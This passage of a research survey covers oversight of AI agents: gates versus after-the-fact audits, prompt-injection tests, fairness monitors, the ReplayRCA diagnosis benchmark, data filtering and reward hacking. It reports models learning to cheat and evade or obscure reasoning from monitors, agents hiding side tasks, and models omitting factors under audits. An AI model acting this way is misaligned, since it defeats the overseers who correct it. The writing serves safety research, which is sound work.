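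Ray then ran an agent through 949 test episodes with and without a gate. The tests included attacks that tried to manipulate the agent through the text it read. With the stricter of two gates, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4. The gate did this by stopping 78% of the agent's calls, and the agent completed 18% of its tasks instead of 25%.

In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For a lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as evidence that blocking changed what the agent did next. An auditor who removed the blocked actions from the old records would have missed these attacks.

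*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction in its method for deciding how much human oversight an agent needs. Developers can test an oversight policy by replaying saved runs if people only accept or escalate the agent's finished work, but if an intervention changes what happens next, they have to run or simulate the agent with the policy in place. An audit can therefore suggest a gate for future runs, but the company needs new runs to find out how well the gate works.

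### Some effects are reversible

Suppose the agent puts the report in a shared folder and finishes its session. An hour later, a reviewer sees this in the trajectory and removes the file before any outsider has opened it. The review came too late to steer the run, but it prevented the disclosure. Some harm from a run occurs only when someone else acts later, and until then an audit may allow the company to prevent it.

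Enforcement theory helps show which rules allow this kind of repair. Khoury and Hallé consider a monitor that must let each action through immediately and can only add actions afterwards. It can enforce a rule that every opened file must eventually be closed, because it can close any file the program leaves open. More generally, this approach suits rules that the monitor can always satisfy with a finite number of corrective steps.

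If the rule for the disclosure register sets no deadline and the monthly review finds a report without an entry, the reviewer can add one, and the company then complies. But the review cannot undo a breach of the rule that financial data must never leave the company, because emailing the data to an outsider is irreversible.

Reversal can also fail partway through. Basin and colleagues describe a system that must respond to a failure by undoing its previous actions in reverse order before it does anything else. A monitor that controls every event, including failures, can enforce this requirement, but one that can only observe failures cannot, because a second failure may occur before the system has finished undoing its actions.

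Even a complete repair may come too late for the task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examines cases in which a forbidden action silently corrupts the data the agent is working with, so that the task can no longer succeed. Blocking the action in time can both prevent the violation and raise the success rate on the benchmark. An audit might lead someone to restore the data, but only after the agent had finished its work with the corrupted version.

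A retrospective audit cannot change what the agent did. Whether it can still prevent the consequences depends on what has happened outside the run by the time someone acts on the findings.

### An expected audit can influence behaviour

People often behave differently when they know someone will check their work, so the expectation of a review can affect a run before the review takes place. A manager who expects a monthly review may set up the agent more cautiously, for instance by requiring approval for every external email.

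An AI system might also respond to the prospect of an audit. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports experiments in which models stated which factors had influenced a result, under various rules for allocating audits. When the allocation depended on what a model reported, five language models tended to leave out factors that had mattered. They responded strongly to explicit incentives and more weakly in repeated rounds with feedback. In a simulated rational agent, a minimum level of auditing that did not depend on the report restored truthful reporting.

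These experiments show that an expected audit can make behaviour worse as well as better. They concern explanations, though, so they don't show whether the report-writing agent would decide not to send an email because it expected a review. Kaptein and colleagues assume that current agents don't plan their way around a company's controls, but call this assumption fragile. An agent with long-term memory and access to its own violation scores could learn to keep each step below the threshold and still reach a forbidden result.

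In these cases, the influence comes from the expectation of a review, which exists while the run can still change. If the company announces a review and cancels it as soon as the run has ended, the run is the same as it would have been with a thorough review, because the manager and the agent have already done whatever the announcement led them to do. A retrospective audit and its findings therefore cannot steer the run, though a credible plan to audit can.

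The plan will probably lose its credibility if the company never audits a run. The company therefore has to do some audits to maintain the plan's effect, and those audits influence later runs.

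## What can be learned from a finished run, and does it help prevent the next failure?

An audit helps later runs only if it finds something the company can change. Some of what auditors look for cannot be known until a run has ended, or until many runs have, but a monitor with a better memory could have found the rest earlier.

### Faults that belong to many runs

Suppose the company also has an agent that handles refund requests. It approves 80 of 100 requests from customers who write in English and 60 of 100 from customers who write in Spanish, although the requests are equally good. Because the refund policy leaves room for judgement, each refusal may look defensible. The fault is the difference between the two rates, which can't be seen in any single trajectory.

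Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed a theory of such faults. They describe a run by its trace, the sequence of states the system passes through, and a system by the set of all its possible traces. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in the set. The rule against sending messages after reading a file is a trace property, so a reviewer can check it one run at a time. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems. A rule that the average response time in each run must be under one second is a trace property, but if the limit applies to the average over all runs, the rule is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable when enough of the others are fast. Equal refund rates are a hyperproperty for the same reason.

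A gate removes some of a system's possible runs, which never breaks a trace property but can break a hyperproperty. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs don't depend on the secret. If it is restricted to the third option, it always reveals the secret. Similarly, a gate that blocks suspicious-looking refunds could create a difference between two groups of customers, even if every refund it lets through complies with the policy.

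A live monitor can check for some of these faults if it keeps a memory across runs. This is demanding in general. According to *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021), such a monitor has to store past traces and recheck the growing set, whereas a monitor for single traces can usually discard them. Refund rates are easy to monitor because the monitor only needs to count requests and approvals for each group. The shared state that Kaptein and colleagues pass to their policies could hold these counts.

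Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, built a tool for this kind of monitoring. A user writes a condition such as

**|P(refund | group A) − P(refund | group B)| ≤ ε**

and the tool issues a warning as soon as the difference exceeds ε. If ε is 0.1, the refund agent's difference of 0.2 triggers a warning. The tool's authors tried it on the Google Play Store's content moderation decisions for December 2025, which EU law obliges the platform to report to a public database. Software made over 90% of the decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German the share often fell below 80%, but it approached 100% at weekends. Nobody could have seen this pattern in a single decision.

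A monitor that warns after only a few observations will often be wrong. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) describes monitors that update their estimate of bias after each observation and give an error bound that tightens as observations accumulate. The usual formula for comparing two rates gives a margin of error of about 39 percentage points for the 20-point difference between rates of 80% and 60% when each group has 10 customers. With 1,000 customers in each group, the margin is about 4 points.

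By the time the warning is reliable, the agent has refused many customers. The company can still pay them. If it connects the tool to the refund system, it can also hold further refusals for a person to check.

Giving a monitor more memory isn't always enough. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several changes to the same software. The agent could still evade monitors that received more of the raw history, but a monitor that tracked links between the changes did markedly better.

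### Outcomes that arrive late

Memory doesn't help if the outcome hasn't happened yet. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a rule for lung cancer patients. The rule uses a model's estimate of each patient's risk of dying within 24 months to clear the patient without human review, flag the case as urgent or send it for ordinary review. The dangerous mistake is to clear a patient who then dies within the 24 months, and nobody can identify that mistake when the rule makes the decision.

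The audit used old records of 123 patients, 28 of whom had died within that time. The model had been developed on patients with a much higher death rate, so the researchers adjusted its risk estimates to fit the new group. Before the adjustment, the rule sent everyone to human review. Afterwards it sent 42.5%, but it cleared an average of 39% of the patients who went on to die.

This barely showed in the standard quality measure, coverage, which went from 91.7% to 91.0%. Coverage is the share of patients whose true outcome is among those the rule still treats as possible. Most patients survived, so a rule can score well mainly by being right about survivors. If 22.8% of patients die, overall coverage of at least 90% guarantees only about 56% coverage among those who die (1 − 0.10/0.228).

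Late outcomes can also be scarce. A version of the rule with a separate threshold for deaths cleared only 1.7% of the patients who died, but it did so by sending 95.6% of all patients to review. It needed at least nine known deaths to set a usable threshold, but the data reserved for this contained seven on average. Li and colleagues warn that one small, retrospective group can't validate a clinical rule. With a second model, based on medical images, the adjustment made almost no difference. The delay in outcomes would affect any monitor of this rule.

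Baumeister and colleagues ran into the same delay with COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Their monitor compares, across racial groups, how often the tool rated reoffenders as high-risk. That requires knowing who reoffended within two years, so the monitor's warnings would come about two years after the predictions.

People can disagree about what counts as a fault even when the record is complete. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, cite the news organisation ProPublica's finding that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score indicated the same risk of reoffending in each group. The two sides disagreed about which measure of fairness to apply, and waiting longer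 would not have resolved that.

### Causes that show only in the whole trajectory

Many failures build up over several steps, but that alone doesn't mean they can be detected only after the run. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a bank transfer that is dangerous because of where the agent found the payee. A gate with a record of the earlier steps can stop that transfer, just as it can stop the report-writing agent's email.

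*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) compares the information available to a gate and to an offline assessor. The gate has the text so far and the proposed action. The assessor has the finished log, including everything that happened after a given step, and sometimes facts about the task that nobody gave the agent. Suppose an agent reads an outdated refund policy at step 5. That step was harmless if the agent finds the current policy at step 10, but it may be where the failure began if the agent never does. The assessor can check the log to find out which happened, but a gate at step 5 has no later steps to check.

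### Testing a diagnosis by replaying the run

A plausible explanation of a failure may still be wrong. Researchers have usually scored diagnoses by whether they match the step that a human annotator or a model marked as decisive. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, object that a failure may have more than one valid repair point. They also cite a finding that simply naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets. Their benchmark, published in October 2026, instead changes a step and measures whether the agent then succeeds.

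The benchmark uses OpsWorld, a simulation of an online retailer's back office with customers, orders, refunds, stock, support tickets and internal documents. An agent, called the worker, gets a task such as paying a customer the compensation due for late deliveries. The traps include an outdated policy next to the current one, a memo with an innocuous title that changes the promised delivery dates, and a second customer with the same name. In the hardest tasks, some information is in images. At the end, a program checks whether the state of the simulated business is exactly right, including whether refunds are correct to the cent.

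When a worker fails, the test proceeds as follows:

1. Another model, the diagnoser, reads the whole run. It learns that the run failed but not why. It names one step and one action to replace the worker's action at that step.
2. The software restores the state before that step by re-executing the recorded actions, and verifies that every result matches the record.
3. It carries out the replacement action, and the same worker continues alone from there. The software repeats this continuation five times.
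4. It also restores the state and repeats the worker's original action, again with five continuations. This is the placebo.

The score is called causal repair:

**causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the placebo**

The placebo is necessary because a worker sometimes succeeds on a second try without help. When the software replayed the worker's own action from a random step, 27.7% of continuations succeeded. The software also discards or shortens free text in the replacement action, so the diagnoser can't pass instructions to the worker.

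In one run of 44 steps, the worker paid a series of refunds and then sent the customer an email that failed the check. Nine of the 13 diagnosers chose to replace the email. For seven of those nine, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five with the placebo, a causal repair of +80 points. Another diagnoser changed the refund amount one step earlier. None of its continuations succeeded, while three of five did with the placebo, so its causal repair was −60 points.

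To exclude failures that might disappear by chance, Canale and Soulis kept a failed run only if the worker had failed the task in at least two of three fresh attempts and succeeded in at most 20% of restarts. This left 62 failures, with 66 steps on average. The best of the 13 diagnosers, Grok 4.7, had a causal repair of +51.3 points (95% confidence interval +40 to +63). Claude Haiku 5.5 came last with +32.3, but reached +47.4 when allowed to reason more. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is not reliable. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

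These results are good evidence that finished runs contain usable information about what went wrong. A model that has read the whole record can often turn a persistent failure into a success with a single action. Always naming the last step was less effective here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +28.1 when it had to choose the last step and +45.2 when it could choose any step.

### Explaining a failure and preventing it

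The benchmark's second part tests whether models can make the same kind of correction without hindsight. Before each irreversible action in a run, such as a refund or an email, a supervisor model sees the run so far and the pending action, and either allows the action or replaces it. It can intervene only once. The software applies the replacement and scores it with a placebo, as before.

The 87 runs were the 62 failures and 25 runs that had succeeded. The supervisor was not told which runs had failed, so it could raise a false alarm by intervening in one of the 25 successes. Each intervention, useful or not, also lowered the score by 5 points. After these deductions, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best average over all 87 runs, at +29.1, closely followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with openly available weights, at +27.5. GPT-6.1 Sol was last of the five supervisors, at +18.1.

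Four of the five supervisors had also served as diagnosers, so Canale and Soulis could compare how well they supervised and diagnosed on the same 62 failures. The scores below do not include a penalty for interrupting.

| Model | Causal repair after the run | Causal repair live | Difference (95% interval) | False alarms in 25 good runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 (−23 to −5) | 3 |
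| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 (−14 to +6) | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 (−10 to +7) | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 (−8 to +14) | 1 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's gap was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the intervals for the other three models are wide enough to include a moderate gap.

GPT-6.1 Sol recognised bad runs well, intervening in all 62 failing runs and in only 3 of the 25 good ones. Its weakness was in choosing the right action at the right moment. In 81% of its interventions on failing runs, it made the worker read something, such as a document or an order, instead of correcting the pending action. For the other supervisors, the share was between 41% and 48%. It also tended to act early. In 40% of the failing runs, it intervened before the step it later named in its own diagnosis. Canale and Soulis suggest that an early instruction to read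 leaves the later decision to the worker, which can then repeat its mistake.

They also considered a simpler explanation, that a supervisor can act only before irreversible actions while a diagnoser can choose any step. But 90% of GPT-6.1 Sol's valid diagnoses named a step where a supervisor could have acted, and their average repair was +48.2. Canale and Soulis leave the most direct test, restricting the diagnoser to those steps, for future work. Differences in effort may also contribute. GPT-6.1 Sol produced about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at each decision, against about 5,900 and 8,700 for the two leading supervisors. However, Claude Haiku 5.5 produced only about 1,700 and showed no gap.

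For a company choosing a live monitor, it is safest to assume that a good record in audits isn't sufficient evidence that a model will monitor well. One model in four is too few to show that auditing and live monitoring abilities generally differ. The workers were all small models, and one of them produced 41 of the 62 failures. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger worker, 210 attempts yielded none that met their criteria. All the failures were honest mistakes in one simulated environment, so the results don't show how well either method would work against an agent that was trying to hide its actions. False alarms also did unusually little harm, because the worker nearly always completed the task anyway.

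### How early a monitor can act

Two other benchmarks from 2026 measure timing more directly. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, studied coding agents that depart from their task in harmful ways, for example by sending out confidential data. They marked the first harmful step in each trajectory and defined the early intervention rate:

**early intervention rate = detected runs flagged between the first harmful step and three steps later ÷ all detected runs**

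A flag before the first harmful step gets no credit, because the agent has done nothing wrong yet. On 108 harmful runs, a language model acting as judge scored 0.89. A guard that searched for 847 suspicious text patterns scored 0.23, and flagging a random step would have scored 0.24. The guard flagged 86% of the harmful runs, but on average its flag came five steps too early. It also flagged 78% of 108 harmless runs, compared with 5.6% for the judge.

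A three-step window is lenient if the first harmful step is irreversible. A flag one step after the report-writing agent has sent its email would count as early, but it would be too late to stop the report from going out. The judge did better on this point than its rate alone shows, because its typical flag came exactly at the first harmful step and the monitors in the test saw each action before execution. It did worse on leaks of confidential data, with a rate of 0.78. The trajectories, which language models generated from known incident patterns, are cleaner than real logs.

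Zhao and colleagues studied ordinary failures, and their early results need similar caution. On the software tasks, their strongest early detector scored 0.81 after a quarter of the run and 0.82 after all of it. But failed runs in this collection tended to be shorter, and a detector that used only the size of the record scored 0.79 after the first quarter. Because a shorter run has a shorter first quarter, the size of that quarter reveals the length of the whole run, which a live monitor wouldn't know. A simple detector that used only the current run's record so far improved from 0.36 after a quarter of the run, which is worse than guessing, to 0.65 at the end.

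### From a diagnosis to the next run

ReplayRCA measures whether a diagnosis can repair the run it came from, in a simulation that software can restore. The finding that repairs that run may not be the most useful one for a company that wants to change later runs.

Canale and Soulis describe a worker that doesn't read the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. A diagnoser can repair the run by making the worker read the policy or by correcting the amount, and the benchmark accepts both. Correcting the amount doesn't help the next customer, but requiring workers to read the current policy before paying any refund could help many later customers. Canale and Soulis therefore say that a study of why agents fail would need labels for the original cause in addition to the benchmark's score.

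Their data contain a promising candidate for such a requirement. Of the 33 failures with some information in images, 17 involved a worker that never opened an attachment. These were easier to repair than the others, with an average causal repair of +50.2 against +27.6, because the diagnoser only had to make the worker look. A company that found this pattern in its audits could have a gate hold every refund until the agent had opened the attachments. Vadlamani and colleagues note that corrections to a system in use are usually needed too quickly for full retraining, which also favours this kind of change. The company could then add the old failures to its tests.

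Canale and Soulis didn't test whether such a gate would reduce failures on new tasks. An agent might look at the images and still fail, as happened in the other 16 cases.

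## Which safeguards belong in training?

Training can change what a model knows and how it tends to behave. These changes are present in every copy of the model, so training suits safeguards that should apply everywhere. By contrast, a gate that holds refunds until the agent has opened the attachments protects only the company that installs it.

This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and can't recall the copies. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer can leave out every gate and monitor. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data they choose, so a safeguard in the weights has to survive that too.

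### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The most direct way to keep a model from knowing something is to remove it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. To avoid working with dangerous material, they measured the models' knowledge of harmless but related biology.

The filter has two stages. A simple program searches each document for blocklisted terms and lets through documents with too few matches, about 92% of the main training collection. A small language model, trained on examples of the unwanted biology, then classifies the rest. The whole process used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

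O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. On one version of the biology test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their unrelated abilities showed no decline. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards added after the main training typically fail within a few hundred steps, probably because they suppress knowledge that is still in the weights. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it did not undo the effect of filtering.

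The filter's main weakness is that filtered models still answered biology questions well when given a passage that contained the answer. An agent with a search tool could find such passages itself, so removing knowledge from the weights doesn't keep the agent from using it. Circuit breaking helped against supplied passages, but no defence withstood them combined with fine-tuning. A developer that controls access to its model could even benefit from this weakness by giving vetted researchers a database of the missing knowledge and withholding it from everyone else.

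Filtering whole documents discards harmless text and may miss short unwanted passages. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from brief quotations in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. In one version, the model still reads an unwanted token but doesn't learn to predict it. In the other, a placeholder replaces the token.

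One study of filtering training data used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology. With token filtering, its largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Document filtering was much less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both methods became more effective as models grew. Models trained with token filtering also learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones, despite an earlier worry that ignorance of a subject would make this harder to train.

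These models are small by current standards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes it as an open question whether filtering remains effective and affordable at the largest scale. The survey also describes an experiment in which deleting some personal information made a model memorise more of the personal information that remained. Developers therefore need to test both whether a filtered model lacks the data they removed and what it does with the data they kept.

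Filtering only suits faults that depend on specific knowledge. The company wants to change the report-writing agent's tendency to read financial data and then send an email, but the agent needs to know how to do both.

### Training from feedback and rules

Developers can change a model's tendencies by rewarding some responses over others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model to predict which one people prefer. Its predictions serve as the reward. A model can also make the comparisons, usually guided by written principles, which is cheaper than using people and covers more cases.

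The result of training depends on the quality of the feedback. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, simulated a grader with a slight bias towards agreement. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered medical questions in which the patient suggested a diagnosis. It earned 1 point for matching a physician's answer and half a point for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. The correct answer always earned more, but training still made the model more likely to endorse patients' mistakes. This may be because agreeing with the patient is easier than working out the diagnosis.

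Faults of this kind can develop between two checkpoints (saved copies of a model), and an average over many checkpoints can hide them. Barez and colleagues describe a study that compared successive checkpoints to find where the reward rose while people's opinion of the responses fell. A statistical model predicted later reward hacking from signs such as the reward model's uncertainty and how varied the responses were. It scored 0.82, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

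Developers can also train a model to reason about written rules. In OpenAI's version, called deliberative alignment, a model receives the relevant rules along with a request and writes out reasoning that applies them. Developers select good examples, delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on the remaining text, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that comply. A model trained this way may handle cases that no example covered, if its reasoning determines its answer.

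All these methods make bad behaviour rarer, but they don't rule it out in a given run. A language model chooses each token according to probabilities, and training can make a harmful choice very unlikely without making it impossible. Suppose that a model does something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 runs. The chance that it happens at least once in n independent runs is

**1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ**

which is about 10% for a company with 1,000 runs. In a million runs, we would expect it about 100 times. The rate may also be higher in situations that differ from those in training. By contrast, a gate that reliably blocks emails to outsiders stops the report however likely the agent is to send it.

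### When the reward rises and the behaviour gets worse

Because feedback can be flawed, developers also need to watch the training run itself. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs that failed, describes a model with 4 billion parameters that learned to answer questions by searching. An earlier reward for correct answers alone had produced disappointing results, so Verma added terms for good habits:

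**reward = correctness + grounding − search costs − repeated searches − invalid actions**

Grounding measures how well the retrieved passages support the answer, and each added term has its own weight. This sum is flawed because the agent can earn points for good habits even when its answer is wrong.

At step 500, the agent correctly answered about 26.8% of questions held out of training. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding was about 88%, but accuracy on the held-out questions had fallen to about 19.9%. The run collapsed around step 1,302. Verma suspected that the response length limit was cutting responses off and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

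The held-out test exposed the problem. Verma also built a log of every trajectory, which records the agent's searches, what they returned and whether the answer relied on the results, and believes the log would have revealed the problem too. That is plausible, since the log can show when an agent searches often but ignores what it finds, but the book doesn't test the claim on this run. The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain, because Verma's early tests used only about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points for each.

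The solution was to multiply the added terms by a factor that depends on correctness:

**reward = F + F × σ(F) × (the added terms)**

F runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the answer overlaps with the correct one. The function σ(F) is 1/(1 + e^(−F)). For a completely wrong answer the factor is 0, so good habits earn nothing. For a perfect answer it is about 0.73. This works only if the agent is at least partly right fairly often. Otherwise the added terms almost never count, and the agent can't learn from them.

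### Changing a training run in progress

When a checkpoint does badly on a test, developers need to be able to act on the result while training continues. Most software for tracking training displays measurements but can't change the training run, like the company's unconnected dashboard. *Interactive Training 2* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source system that connects the measurements to controls over the run.

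The training program declares in advance which settings may change and which actions are available. Settings can include the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), the mixture of data sources and the difficulty of the tasks. Actions can include running a test, saving or loading a checkpoint, pausing and stopping. A person, a script or an AI agent can request any of these changes or actions through the same interface, though developers can hide dangerous actions from the agent.

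A request can arrive at any time, but it takes effect only at a control point, a place in the training program where a change is safe. Suppose a researcher wants to lower the learning rate from 0.00003 to 0.00002. The request enters a queue and receives an identifier. At the next control point, the program checks that the new value is within the permitted range, applies it and records the result before taking the next training step. Earlier changes to the weights remain unless someone loads an earlier checkpoint.

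The journal records in order the measurements, requests, results, checkpoints and the AI agent's plans. In one example, the agent requested a checkpoint at 6:01:46, and two seconds later the journal recorded that the program had saved one at step 200, with the model's error at that point. A reviewer can later find out who asked for a change, whether it succeeded and what happened next.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the system on five training tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. On one of them, accuracy on the hardest arithmetic puzzles rose from 3.2% to 23.2% over eight rounds. This result doesn't show how much the changes made during a run contributed, because the comparison wasn't controlled and each round started with a new model and a new plan. Training pauses while the agent reasons, and a permitted change can still be bad. For high-stakes use, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding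 approval gates, resource limits and rules for rolling back.

These are tools for acting on a run, and developers still have to decide when to use them. Barez and colleagues propose a loop with four steps:

1. Monitor a chosen quantity at checkpoints.
2. Define its acceptable range in advance, along with the response if it leaves that range.
3. Intervene when it does, for example by changing the data or returning to an earlier checkpoint.
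4. Test the model again, and check that the problem doesn't come back as training continues.

For Verma's run, the rule might have been to pause if held-out accuracy fell by 5 points while the reward rose. Training would then have stopped by step 1,000 and resumed from step 500 with a better reward function. Setting the rule in advance matters because a rising reward looks like a reason to continue.

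According to Barez and colleagues, no published system carries out the whole loop at scale. Anthropic came close when it discarded three days of training, but its staff acted on signs of trouble they noticed rather than on a limit set beforehand. Barez and colleagues also warn that nearly all the evidence for early signs inside a model comes from completed training runs. Researchers already knew what had happened and looked back for a signal, so it isn't clear how often the same signals would raise false alarms in a new run.

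### When a monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward

Penalising a model in training whenever a monitor flags something can teach the model to evade the monitor, even one that works well in operation. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the behaviour or by continuing it in a form the monitor misses, and reinforcement learning strengthens whichever gets more reward.

This warning comes from the research behind OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor. According to Wong and colleagues, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising the model for what the monitor flagged could fail to stop the cheating and could lead to reasoning that obscured it.

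Wong and colleagues studied when this happens. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let it pass the tests without solving the problem, and repeated each experiment ten times. One monitor was a larger language model that read the answers, and another was a probe, a small program that reads Qwen's internal activity. Qwen still learned to cheat in most runs when either monitor was used to apply a simple penalty.

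For comparison, they simulated monitors that made errors at random. These suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. The reward explains why errors with a pattern are worse. Passing the tests earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time and a model that solves 35% of the problems honestly, the average rewards are roughly:

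- **cheating:** 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
- **honest attempt:** 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honesty therefore earns more reward than cheating as long as the monitor keeps catching 90% of the cheating. If the model finds a kind of cheating that the monitor catches less than 75% of the time, that kind earns more reward than honesty. No such kind exists if the monitor's errors are random. A test of the monitor before training can't reveal this weakness, because the model only starts searching for it during training.

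A second monitor provides less protection than we might expect. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. When Wong and colleagues gave the same answers to three judges that weren't used in training, those judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. The judges probably share some weaknesses, so a developer can't assume that a monitor is still reliable just because it was kept out of the reward.

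A stronger penalty suppressed more cheating, but with probes it also came with more evasion. At the most extreme setting, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. A gentler method is to drop flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them. With probes, this kept the model's internal activity from shifting to avoid detection, though some runs still learned kinds of cheating that the probe had never been able to detect. With language models as judges, it brought no benefit.

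Developers can apply such pressure by accident. OpenAI found that it had done so to some models' chain-of-thought (CoT), investigated, and concluded that substantial effects were unlikely. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the outside reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Anthropic had similar accidents. A fault in the weights persists just as a safeguard does, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that if developers use the affected models to start off the reasoning of later ones, the later models could partly inherit the obscured reasoning.

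### Repairing the link between reasoning and action

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is only useful if the reasoning is connected to what the model does. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward this connection directly. For each prompt, the model makes 16 attempts, each with its own reasoning and output. The added reward for an attempt is based on

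**log(probability of the output given its own reasoning) − log(average probability of the output given each attempt's reasoning)**

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the difference in log probability is log 4, or about 1.4. If both probabilities are 0.2, the difference is 0, and the reasoning adds no information about this output beyond the prompt. On mathematics problems with a flawed grader, a model trained against a monitor learned to fool it. Adding this reward reduced both the fooling and the cheating. This kind of monitoring requires a connection between the reasoning and the output, but that connection doesn't guarantee success, since the reasoning could be informative about the output and still omit the one fact the monitor needs.

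The same approach can partly repair a model afterwards. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and conceal it from a monitor. Further training then rewarded informative reasoning without using the monitor's verdicts. The full method also limits how much the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning can change, so that the model can't easily turn its reasoning into a private code.

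| Model | Cheating that the monitor flags | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After the repair, without the limit | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After the repair, with the limit | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Rewarding longer reasoning alone raised detection to only 3.9%, so length explains little of the gain. But even with the full method, the monitor misses more than 60% of the cheating, and not creating the problem is safer.

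### The case for using the verdict anyway

Keeping monitors out of the reward also has drawbacks. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, every run with the hardest problems and no monitor ended in cheating. Ordinary rewards are imperfect measures of what developers want, and a monitor can fill some of the gaps. Leaving the monitor out doesn't guarantee that the model's reasoning will stay informative either. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that training on a flawed reward makes a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor. It suggests that this happens because the model learns to exploit the reward but reasons mainly about what the prompt mentions.

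Better design can also make the penalty safer. Wong and colleagues combined more sensitive monitors and easier problems with a stronger judge or, for probes, the removal of flagged attempts. In the medical task, these changes reduced agreement with patients' mistakes to the level of a model trained without the biased grader, with little or no loss in performance. In a biography-writing task, the improved judge stopped the model from inventing facts to earn points for detail, but the improved probe helped only slightly. Even without a monitor, easier problems cut the share of programming runs that ended in cheating from 100% to 60%, probably because honest work was rewarded more often.

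These results come from one small model that didn't write out its reasoning, in tasks where the researchers already knew the loophole. They support using a monitor's verdict in training when the fault is well understood and developers can check for it independently. When the fault is unknown, it seems wiser to send the verdict to people who can repair the tasks, as OpenAI's staff did when they patched the bugs that made cheating possible. Repairing the tasks removes the loophole without adding a penalty for being caught to the reward.

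## Which safeguards belong in evaluation?

Developers need evaluation to find loopholes before they can repair them, and to learn roughly how often a trained habit fails before they can rely on it. The results can lead a developer to stop a release, limit who gets access, or set conditions on use, although testing by itself doesn't make the model safer.

Anthropic did all of these with one family of models in 2026. In April, it withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of concerns about its hacking ability (Space Daily, *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public*, 2026). In June, it released the next model in two versions, a restricted Mythos 5 and a public Fable 5 (Schenck, *Anthropic's too-scary-to-release AI hacking tool is actually coming out*, 2026). The November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, follow the same pattern. When Fable's classifiers block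 a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

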